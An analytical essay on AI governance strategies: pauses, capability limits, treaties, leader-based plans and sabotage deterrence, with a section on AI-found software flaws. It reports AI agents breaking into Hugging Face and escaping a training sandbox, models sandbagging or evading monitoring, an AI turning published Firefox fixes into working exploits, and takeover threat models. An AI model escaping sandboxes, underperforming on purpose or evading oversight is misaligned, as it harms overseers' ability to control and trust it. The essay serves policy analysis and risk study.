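Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Outsiders have tried to work out how much of this was due to the model. The most thorough public review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks.

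The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI studied, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Users elsewhere reported few false alarms. A Cisco executive quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said this let defenders focus on the most pressing risks.

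To defend against a software flaw, somebody has to find it and write a fix, and users have to install the fix. For the browser experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

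The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Firefox's makers have since fixed. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed. Even so, the experiment shows how publishing a fix can help attackers, who can use it to locate the flaw. If published fixes for flaws found through Project Glasswing take weeks to be installed, the last stage of the defence could be the most dangerous. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow.

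### The case for open release

Critics of Anthropic's approach argue that restricting the best models hurts defenders more than attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that attackers could already secretly use an open-weight model nearly as good as Mythos, while most defenders had no access to Mythos itself. Open-weight models also let a hospital or bank search its own software for vulnerabilities without sending anything to an AI company.

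In April, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert added two political arguments in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that the world should not have to depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure, and that if the United States stopped making the best open models, another country would make them and gain the resulting influence.

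Lambert also argued that few attackers could afford such a model, since running one the size of Mythos might take around 100 advanced chips and cost $10,000 a day. This argument now looks weak because a long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model was as capable as Mythos.

By early autumn, Lambert thought events had supported the case for openness. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible harm, so Lambert reasoned that an open-weight Mythos in April would probably have been "more or less fine". A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends the earlier view, but nervously, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes the software industry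 will have to make.

The lack of a disaster after GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence about the risk in April than Lambert's original argument implied. By the time its weights came out, defenders had spent almost five months using better models to fix flaws. If Barry's estimate is right, GLM-5.3 was also weaker than Mythos Preview. Nobody could have taken back an open-weight Mythos if the optimistic forecast had been wrong.

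The two sides are closer than the argument suggests. Lambert called it a "total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do, and this delay is the same thing as Toner's adaptation buffer. Open release after such a delay would still give defenders cheap, private tools, and the wait would be their only drawback. But nobody can make every open-weight developer wait, and the lag in hacking ability is already close to six months or shorter.

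Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone to have one on their desk. That is probably right over several years, but the leader's safeguards can still reduce exposure. In the worked example, criminals can get dangerous models from month 9 onwards, and the safeguards still spare the power companies six months of exposure if their defence is quick and nine months if it is slow.

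## Pauses, capability limits and treaties

Adaptation offers little protection against an AI that escapes human control, so some researchers want developers to stop before they build one. This would work almost by definition if everyone stopped, but if any developer continues, the result depends partly on how long the others stop.

If the leading developers pause and a developer *d* months behind them continues at its old speed, it catches up after *d* months and then passes them. A pause therefore requires every developer whose lag is shorter than the pause to comply. A one-month pause might require only a few American companies to comply. A six-month pause also requires the best Chinese developers, and a permanent ban requires everyone who could ever catch up.

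### Calls for everyone to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. To secure compliance, it asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter did not specify how to verify the pause, and no leading lab announced one in response.

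In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a broader statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. Because the ban has no fixed end date, development wouldn't resume after six months whether or not it had become safer. But the ban could also last long enough for a country five years behind to catch up and defeat the plan.

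Neither text gives a developer a new reason to comply. Both rely on governments to supply one.

### When one company or one country stops

Companies sometimes pause development voluntarily. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment for experiments. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it was still one of the leading developers in December.

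A company can pause on its own to repair its sandbox, but such a pause does much less to reduce the risk from the whole industry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes employees asking the American government to help build a plan for slowing down, which suggests that many people inside the companies agree.

If a whole country stopped, it would gain more time, though perhaps not much more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Raschka's more recent figure, a 93-day lag for the best open-weight model, would roughly halve that. If American companies were two years from building a dangerous system and Chinese companies were three months behind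 them, a permanent American pause would postpone the system from month 24 to month 27.

A pause can also make later progress faster. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, favoured in principle a lasting, enforced global pause that included the production of some computer chips. But he thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone, while chip production continued, would have more ambiguous effects. Developers could use the extra chips to catch up quickly afterwards, and work could move to countries with laxer rules. For example, if the supply of chips doubled every year, developers would have four times as much computing power after a two-year pause. They could then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made in two steps, with less chance to study the models in between.

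Holden Karnofsky, who later led Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework, held a similar view in 2023. He wanted the world to pause all work on making AI generally more capable, including better algorithms and more hardware, but feared that campaigners would get a partial pause instead. Researchers might move to countries without a pause. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve their models in other ways, making progress extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Badly drafted rules could amount to an honour system, in which the people most worried about the risks dropped out and left AI development to those least worried. Karnofsky disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president.

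The main reply is that a partial pause can lead to a fuller one. Karnofsky accepted this for an American moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support. He thought it would probably be good, even with weak enforcement and no limits on hardware, because it would signal to other countries that the danger was serious. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement. Both pauses would cover only American developers at first, so his verdicts differ mainly because he expected the first to last and others to join it.

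In the earlier race between developers A and B, the total risk was 20%. If A stops for good, B wins and the risk rises to B's 30%. Suppose, however, that stopping might also persuade governments to agree on a worldwide stop that cuts the risk to 5%. A's decision would then lower the overall risk only if the chance of persuading them was above 40%. A real company would probably need strong evidence of danger to have that much influence, and Karnofsky also warned that if a pause seemed unnecessary in hindsight, people might conclude that its advocates had raised a false alarm. But if any developer can cause the disaster, not just the winner, A lowers the risk by stopping even if it influences nobody.

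Christiano preferred to prepare for a pause through safety frameworks that state in advance when a developer must stop. He thought a worldwide pause would be much more feasible once developers had good standards and clear evidence of danger. A commenter on his post objected that a stop was less likely if people with influence over policy did not know that experts considered it the ideal. The two strategies are compatible, since a company can publish its conditions for stopping and also say it would prefer everyone to stop now.

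Christiano estimated that very good safety frameworks could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. When a sceptical reader asked how, he said he was "absolutely imagining international coordination". His post had warned that developers were unlikely to adopt voluntary commitments universally, but anyone who quoted only the tenfold figure would miss that it assumes international coordination.

### A ban in one country

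A law can compel developers who would ignore an open letter. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

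A US federal law would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading American developers, so their compliance would no longer depend on goodwill. But Congress cannot directly stop Moonshot or Zhipu from training a model in China, or Mistral from training one in France. An American company might also try to move its research abroad.

Whether such a ban would lower the risk depends on the kind of danger. In the five-developer example, the total risk is 67.2% if nobody complies. If the ban stops three American developers, leaving two foreign ones that each carry a 20% risk, the total falls to 36%. If only the first developer to build superintelligence matters, the ban means that one of the two foreign developers would be first. It then reduces the risk only if they are more careful than the Americans would have been, or if somebody uses the extra time well, for instance by negotiating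 a treaty.

The bill's breadth also affects its chances. In November, the magazine *Reason* argued that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be cheaper to obey because companies could keep selling their current products. But it would be harder to enforce, since the forbidden work would happen inside the companies, out of public view.

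In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's call for mandatory American safety rules and compatible international standards for when development should slow or stop. The company would apply the frontier rules only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and does not want them to become "open-weights policy by another name". But Lehane expects open models to approach today's frontier. A rule that stopped the leading laboratories and exempted open models would be useful only until the open models caught up.

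### Limits that the leading labs would share

Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared capability limits would cover foreign labs that agreed to join. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved or as people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

To measure capability, they suggest *perplexity*, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". When a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every word, or part of a word, that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the one that did, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. Averaging over a large body of text gives the model's loss, and:

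perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers usually measure perplexity after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. He also published OpenAI's own perplexity results. Perplexity is attractive partly because it reflects better training methods as well as bigger computers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers it a much better basis for limits than computing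 power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

Altman and Brockman argue that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules. But as Constantin points out, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

Suppose the leaders stop at the limit for six months and an outsider is three months behind. The outsider reaches the limit in month 3 and could be three months ahead by month 6. The leaders would then have to break their agreement or let a less careful company take the lead. They might catch up quickly if they had spent the pause finding better training methods, but the agreement would then have led to a sudden burst of progress.

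### How to obey the limit and still get ahead

A lab that joined could also stay within the limit without slowing down much. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's contribution but identified three drawbacks of using pretraining loss as a limit. The first is that it doesn't account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for tasks such as solving science problems or writing working programs.

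Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and the losses come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
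| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule that forbade losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Although a low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, a high loss does not reliably rule that out.

The second drawback is that developers can manipulate the number. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, Kaplan's point was that a change in training could worsen the measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost to the company. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z would assign zero probability to every word containing it,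 so its perplexity would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice a missing letter, but subtler changes are harder to judge, because a company might have an innocent reason to divide text into different units or to train its model to predict several words at once. Companies also currently measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so their figures are not directly comparable. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think an outside body could fix that fairly easily by testing every lab on the same text.

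Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A developer that limited only pretraining could therefore end up with a more dangerous model that was no less capable. Larsen and colleagues think later training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

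Karnofsky's 2023 worry about bans on large training runs applies here almost unchanged. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could still look for better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. Larsen and colleagues add that somebody could leak or steal the unused methods, which would help developers outside the agreement, and that any signatory that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. They would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining as well.

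Another option is to limit how much computing power a company spends on improving its models' capabilities. A company could evade the limit by calling the same work safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They propose exempting some work, partly so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on safety, but they would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI.

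Kaplan recommends measuring three more things: how capable models are after training, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. He also suggests placing independent auditors inside the labs, since outsiders cannot test models that a company keeps to itself. These changes would make it much harder for a signatory to comply with the agreement's wording while defeating its purpose, but they would do nothing about a lab that refused to sign.

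Larsen and colleagues still think even the simple version would be useful if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because labs could improve the standard over time. This seems right for a short agreement among the closest rivals. Two companies that each fear the other's next model would gain some time even with an imperfect measure, as long as nobody else was about to overtake them.

### A treaty to halt development

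Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a much more ambitious plan. They think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could easily kill everyone, and that researchers are not on course to make it safe in time. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

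The agreement starts with limits on training, measured in *FLOP*, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit would prevent a developer from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

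The coalition would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

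If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, then 16 of them could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. So a small group that stayed within the limit on chips could still carry out an unapproved run quickly, but a prohibited one only very slowly.

Inspectors in the monitored facilities would check whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one, at first through physical access. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips to allow more uses with fewer inspections. The United States and China could each gather their own evidence, so neither would have to trust the other or a shared inspectorate.

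The coalition would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same number of operations. The restrictions would cover work that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want to keep the restrictions as narrow as possible and to draw on governments' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research.

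Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join once the two leading powers have, partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. The coalition could impose economic sanctions on countries that refused. Scher and colleagues believe a sufficiently worried coalition could bring potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. If that meant sabotaging data centres, the plan would depend on deterrence as well as law.

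### Secret projects, refusals and better algorithms

The treaty is the only one of these proposals designed throughout on the assumption that some people will cheat. How well would it cope?

A training run at frontier scale would be hard to hide. At the same speed per chip, performing 10²⁶ FLOP in six months would take about 6,300 H100s, worth around $200 million at 2025 prices. Whoever ran it would have to divert thousands of tracked chips, power them and keep the staff quiet. But performing 10²⁴ FLOP in six months would take only about 63 chips, worth $2 million, which could fit in an ordinary office building. The treaty is therefore much better at preventing huge secret runs than runs just above its limit, which is tolerable only while the smaller runs are not dangerous.

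Better algorithms could change that. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. If 10²⁶ is the right order of magnitude, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would bring a frontier model of 2026 within the treaty's limit. The cost of GPT-3's performance fell to a tenth in two years, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take four years. The gain needed may be smaller, since many of the Claude models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

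Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable, possibly much more, before an agreement takes effect. Governments could lower the limit, but that would restrict more harmless work and require inspectors to look for smaller groups of chips. The agreement would therefore rely more and more on its restrictions on research. These are also the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can have a good idea without a data centre and test it on a few legal chips.

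Existing AI models add to the problem. According to Lehane, OpenAI's agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. The treaty would let such models keep running, so inspectors would need to know both what those models were working on and whether chips were training new ones. Otherwise a country could comply with the training limit while using thousands of permitted agents to search for an algorithm that would make the limit useless.

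A state that openly refused to take part would not need to hide anything. With 10,000 H100s, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just under four months. Sanctions and a block on new chips would make this harder, unless it already had enough chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American-Chinese pact without global enforcement would hold only until the next-closest country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The coalition would have roughly that long to win over or restrain the holdouts. It might have to offer them a lot, because OpenAI acknowledges that countries increasingly see the most capable AI as vital to their security.

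The plan has no way to handle a refusal by the United States or China, since no coalition could force either to join. If one of them joined and later left, it could quickly expand training, because factories would still be making AI chips under the agreement and the country could switch chips from permitted work to training. Christiano feared the same rapid catch-up from a pause that did not cover hardware. In the audit's terms, the treaty assumes compliance by these two governments and tries to secure it from everyone else.

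### Objections to the treaty

The most obvious objection is that no government is close to signing such an agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but they think it is worth having a text ready in case an accident or a breakthrough changes leaders' minds. They have also outlined a version that governments could introduce in stages. They argue that waiting will make an agreement harder, because more countries will have chips and chip factories. This is a good reason to prepare a treaty, but it doesn't make one more likely to be ready in time.

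Inspections could also reveal commercial or military secrets. Scher and colleagues list this among the plan's drawbacks, along with losses to industry, the loss of the American lead in AI, and the loss of benefits that more capable AI might have brought. Controls built into the chips could reduce the need for inspectors, but only if each side believed the other could not tamper with them. A government might cheat too if it suspected the other side of cheating but could not prove it.

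The treaty could also give dangerous powers to the governments that run it. They would monitor computing, decide which research was legal and pressure countries that disagreed. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the treaty's governing council. Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it could respond quickly if better algorithms made the limits obsolete. They admit that the plan creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule but think the current course creates more, because governments could use increasingly powerful AI for surveillance, propaganda and police repression.

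That comparison depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably be more afraid of decades of joint control by two governments. The new powers might also outlast the danger, since the governments that benefited from them would help decide when AI development was safe enough to resume.

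People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much a halt would achieve. A commenter on Christiano's post guessed that a strong treaty that came into force would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%, partly because alignment might be too difficult to solve in the time gained. Christiano was more optimistic, and thought a world that had stopped a $10 trillion industry for years over safety concerns would put far more effort into the problem than today's developers do. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of holding off development for many years if researchers came to understand the risk well enough.

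## Plans that depend on a leading developer

Pauses and treaties require many developers or governments to act together. Other strategies rely on one careful company or country to use its lead while most others carry on as before. These strategies need fewer parties to comply, but no other party can replace the leader if it doesn't.

### Plans for different amounts of cooperation

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five strategies against an AI takeover, one more than the title lists, and sorts them by how much political will they need.

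| Plan | Who is trying | What they have for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a mostly unwilling company | A limited share of the computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Each row is in effect a pattern of compliance. Plan A is the closest to full compliance, while Plan D assumes that even the leading company will do little.

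Greenblatt estimates a 7% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* gives the estimate as about 45% for Plan D, which it describes as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place.

Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D. *The current bottleneck is political will* uses the estimates to argue for building political will, since moving from D to A would remove about 84% of the risk. Moving from E to D lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and moving from D to A lowers it by 38, so the better priority depends heavily on which move is easier to bring about, which the estimates don't measure. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point likelier to replace D would reduce the risk as much as a recruitment drive that made D 1.3 points likelier to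 replace E. The estimates are also one researcher's tentative guesses, and a world willing to adopt Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each scenario for four dangers, including "lock-in", where harmful conditions such as a worldwide dictatorship become permanent.

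| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
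| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back because rivals might wreck their projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour the halt, which Scher later helped turn into a draft treaty. Their ratings depend on their view that alignment may take decades. Someone who expected it to take a few months would rate the risk of losing control under the national project much lower.

Like Plan C, the national project relies on a leader, but the leader is a country rather than a company. Barnett and Scher list seven ways it could fail, including too small a lead, the spread of dangerous abilities to terrorists, war, misalignment and abuse of power by the government in charge. Any one of these would be enough to make the project fail. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each, its overall chance of success would be only 48%.

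This is the main argument for "breadth-first" planning, which means preparing for several scenarios instead of relying on one long chain of steps. Karnofsky, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, recommends working on alignment research, safety standards, information security, and a successful but careful AI company. Each should help somewhat even if people neglect the others. Barnett and Scher similarly point out that protecting model weights and finding out what other countries' AI can do would be useful for both a national project and a halt.

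If three independent measures each had a 50% chance of averting a disaster, the chance that all three failed would be 12.5%. But if all three required the leading company to be careful, a careless leader would cause all of them to fail. A planner who spreads effort across many measures should therefore choose ones that depend on different parties.

### How a company would spend its lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have written what they call a very rough draft of a roadmap for Plan C. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

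The leading company would first keep improving its models until they could take over AI research and safety research from people. It would then stop making them more capable in general, and use most of its lead to align them and make them better at safety work.

Waiting helps because more capable models can do more of the safety research. If AI doubles the speed of that research today and will make it ten times as fast at the critical point, a five-month pause would produce 10 months' worth of research now or 50 months' worth later. But a company that waits too long may no longer be able to control its models. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* therefore recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires.

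Handing over means letting the AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, make the strategic decisions, and deal with outside dangers such as reckless competitors. For this to go well, the AIs must be good at these tasks and must not secretly work against people. The company must also keep part of its lead so that the AIs can proceed carefully after the handover.

Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways in which the leader, or its AIs, could then prevent competitors from building a misaligned superintelligence:

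- Give them the alignment method, if it is cheap enough that they will use it.
- Stay ahead of them.
- Persuade governments to stop them or make them use the method.
- Sabotage their projects.

Plan C only postpones the problem of compliance. Sharing the alignment method works only if other developers adopt it, and regulation depends on governments enforcing it. The leader could outrace or sabotage its competitors without their consent, but a slow alignment method would make it hard to stay ahead.

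The leader could also let itself be overtaken, put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever builds the most powerful AI. OpenAI's Charter makes a similar promise to assist a rival, but only a careful one. Giving up the lead would also be credible evidence that the leader took the danger seriously. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would almost certainly refuse. They add that competitors might fail to apply the research, but warn that this argument could be self-serving.

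If the research shows that alignment is not feasible in time, the leader can still use its models to produce strong demonstrations of the danger, as Karnofsky suggests. These might persuade governments to impose restrictions that a single company cannot.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably Plan C's most likely outcome, and they expect real companies to act much less sensibly than the roadmap recommends.

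### When a six-month lead shrinks to three

Suppose a company is six months ahead when it reaches the critical point. It plans to pause for five months and keep one month in reserve. Then something halves its lead, but the company does not notice and completes the pause.

| What happens | When the rival draws level | Position after the five-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 6 | The leader is 1 month ahead |
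| A thief gives the rival secrets worth three months of work | Month 3 | The rival is 2 months ahead |
| The rival learns to copy the leader's models twice as fast, but cannot improve on them | Month 3 | They are level |
| A breakthrough doubles the rival's speed | Month 3 | The rival is 4 months ahead, at the old speed |

The leader needs to know why its lead has shrunk as well as by how much, because a rival that has made its own breakthrough will keep going when the leader stops, while one that can only copy will have to stop too. Greenblatt and Larsen argue that if Chinese progress came mostly from leaked American models and methods, the United States would lose almost nothing by slowing down early.

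If the leader discovers a theft immediately, it can shorten the pause to two months and keep its one-month reserve. This cuts the research time by three-fifths, although the lead has only halved, because the reserve has to stay the same size. A breakthrough that makes the rival twice as fast as the leader is worse. After a two-month pause, the rival would be behind by two months of work at the leader's pace, and it would catch up in another two months.

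Pausing also gives thieves more time. A 5% chance of success each month would become a 23% chance over five months. Barnett and Scher think companies protect their research secrets poorly now. Karnofsky is more hopeful, because even imperfect security could make a theft take months, and a thief who got the weights might still lack the software and know-how to make full use of them.

### What the leader has to be, know and do

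A plan that relies on a careful leader fails if the leader is careless, and outsiders can't reliably tell in advance whether it will be. Karnofsky points out that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, a company can always argue that it must move fast now to have influence later. A company that will stop at that point could behave the same way beforehand as one that never will.

The leader also has to know that it leads. Anthropic's commitment to delay when it has a clear lead depends on this, and so would a national project. Barnett and Scher explain that testing a rival's models may not be enough, because a developer can make a model do badly on purpose or lock its best abilities behind a password, and researchers do not know how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Some projects may be entirely secret. A company that believes it is six months ahead when it is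 only two months ahead will pause for too long and lose the race, while a company that underestimates its lead will waste time it could have spent on safety.

Leads also seem to be getting shorter. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at roughly two to three months, compared with an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. The gap narrowed while the United States was tightening controls on chip exports. Raschka's estimate for open-weight models is similar. A company with a three-month lead that kept one month in reserve could pause for only two months, close to the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan C.

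Finally, the leader must be able to influence trailing developers. If any developer can cause a catastrophe, a perfectly safe leader removes only its own share of the risk. In the five-developer example, that would lower the total risk only from 67.2% to 59%. These plans make much more sense if the first developer to build very powerful AI determines what the others can do, or if the leader finds a safety method that the others will use.

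### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that other countries would wait to see what a leader did with superintelligence. A country that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect countries to sabotage any rival that comes close to building it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

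The attacks could start with spying and then become more severe. An insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, a country could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and eventually fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, and expect the threat of sabotage to deter countries from trying.

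MAIM relies on this threat instead of a promise to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and no country could be sure that the others had stopped. Under MAIM, a country that refuses to hold back loses its project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts this as an advantage over racing, since mutual deterrence slows both sides.

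But MAIM needs a lot of cooperation. Countries have to leave their data centres open to attack. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, but Hendrycks and colleagues still want formal understandings against it, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Countries also have to keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue governments, because threats may not deter them. And they need to make clear which provocations would lead to which attacks, and preferably allow inspections, so that nobody mistakes a data centre running a consumer chatbot for an attempt to dominate the world.

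The strategy could fail because of timing even if everyone understood it. Barnett and Scher explain that countries have to detect and stop a dangerous project before it succeeds. If a secret project needs four months, and its rivals take three months to discover it and two more to sabotage it, they will be a month too late. They would have even less warning if a country could get the ability it wanted by training an existing model a little more.

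Security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the project. That balance may not last, since the victim of each attack could learn how to block the next. If data centres became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. According to *Against racing to AGI*, that would be dangerously unstable.

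MAIM also does little about companies racing within one country. The American government is unlikely to sabotage OpenAI to stop it from overtaking Google, so it would have to restrain both by law. Barnett and Scher warn that the United States and China might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, even if they believed that neither wanted to dominate the other.

Plan C and MAIM could interfere with each other. If a company pauses with the world's most capable model and plans to use it to restrain competitors, a foreign government may see this as the start of a bid for dominance. That government has more reason to attack as the company's chances of success improve.

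### Racing and concentrated power

If safety depends on a careful company being ahead, every company that considers itself careful has a reason to speed up. If two of them speed up, neither gains a lead, and both reach dangerous abilities sooner.

Some critics also doubt that there is a race to win. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. The Asia Society sees no point at which a leader would be safe from imitation, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

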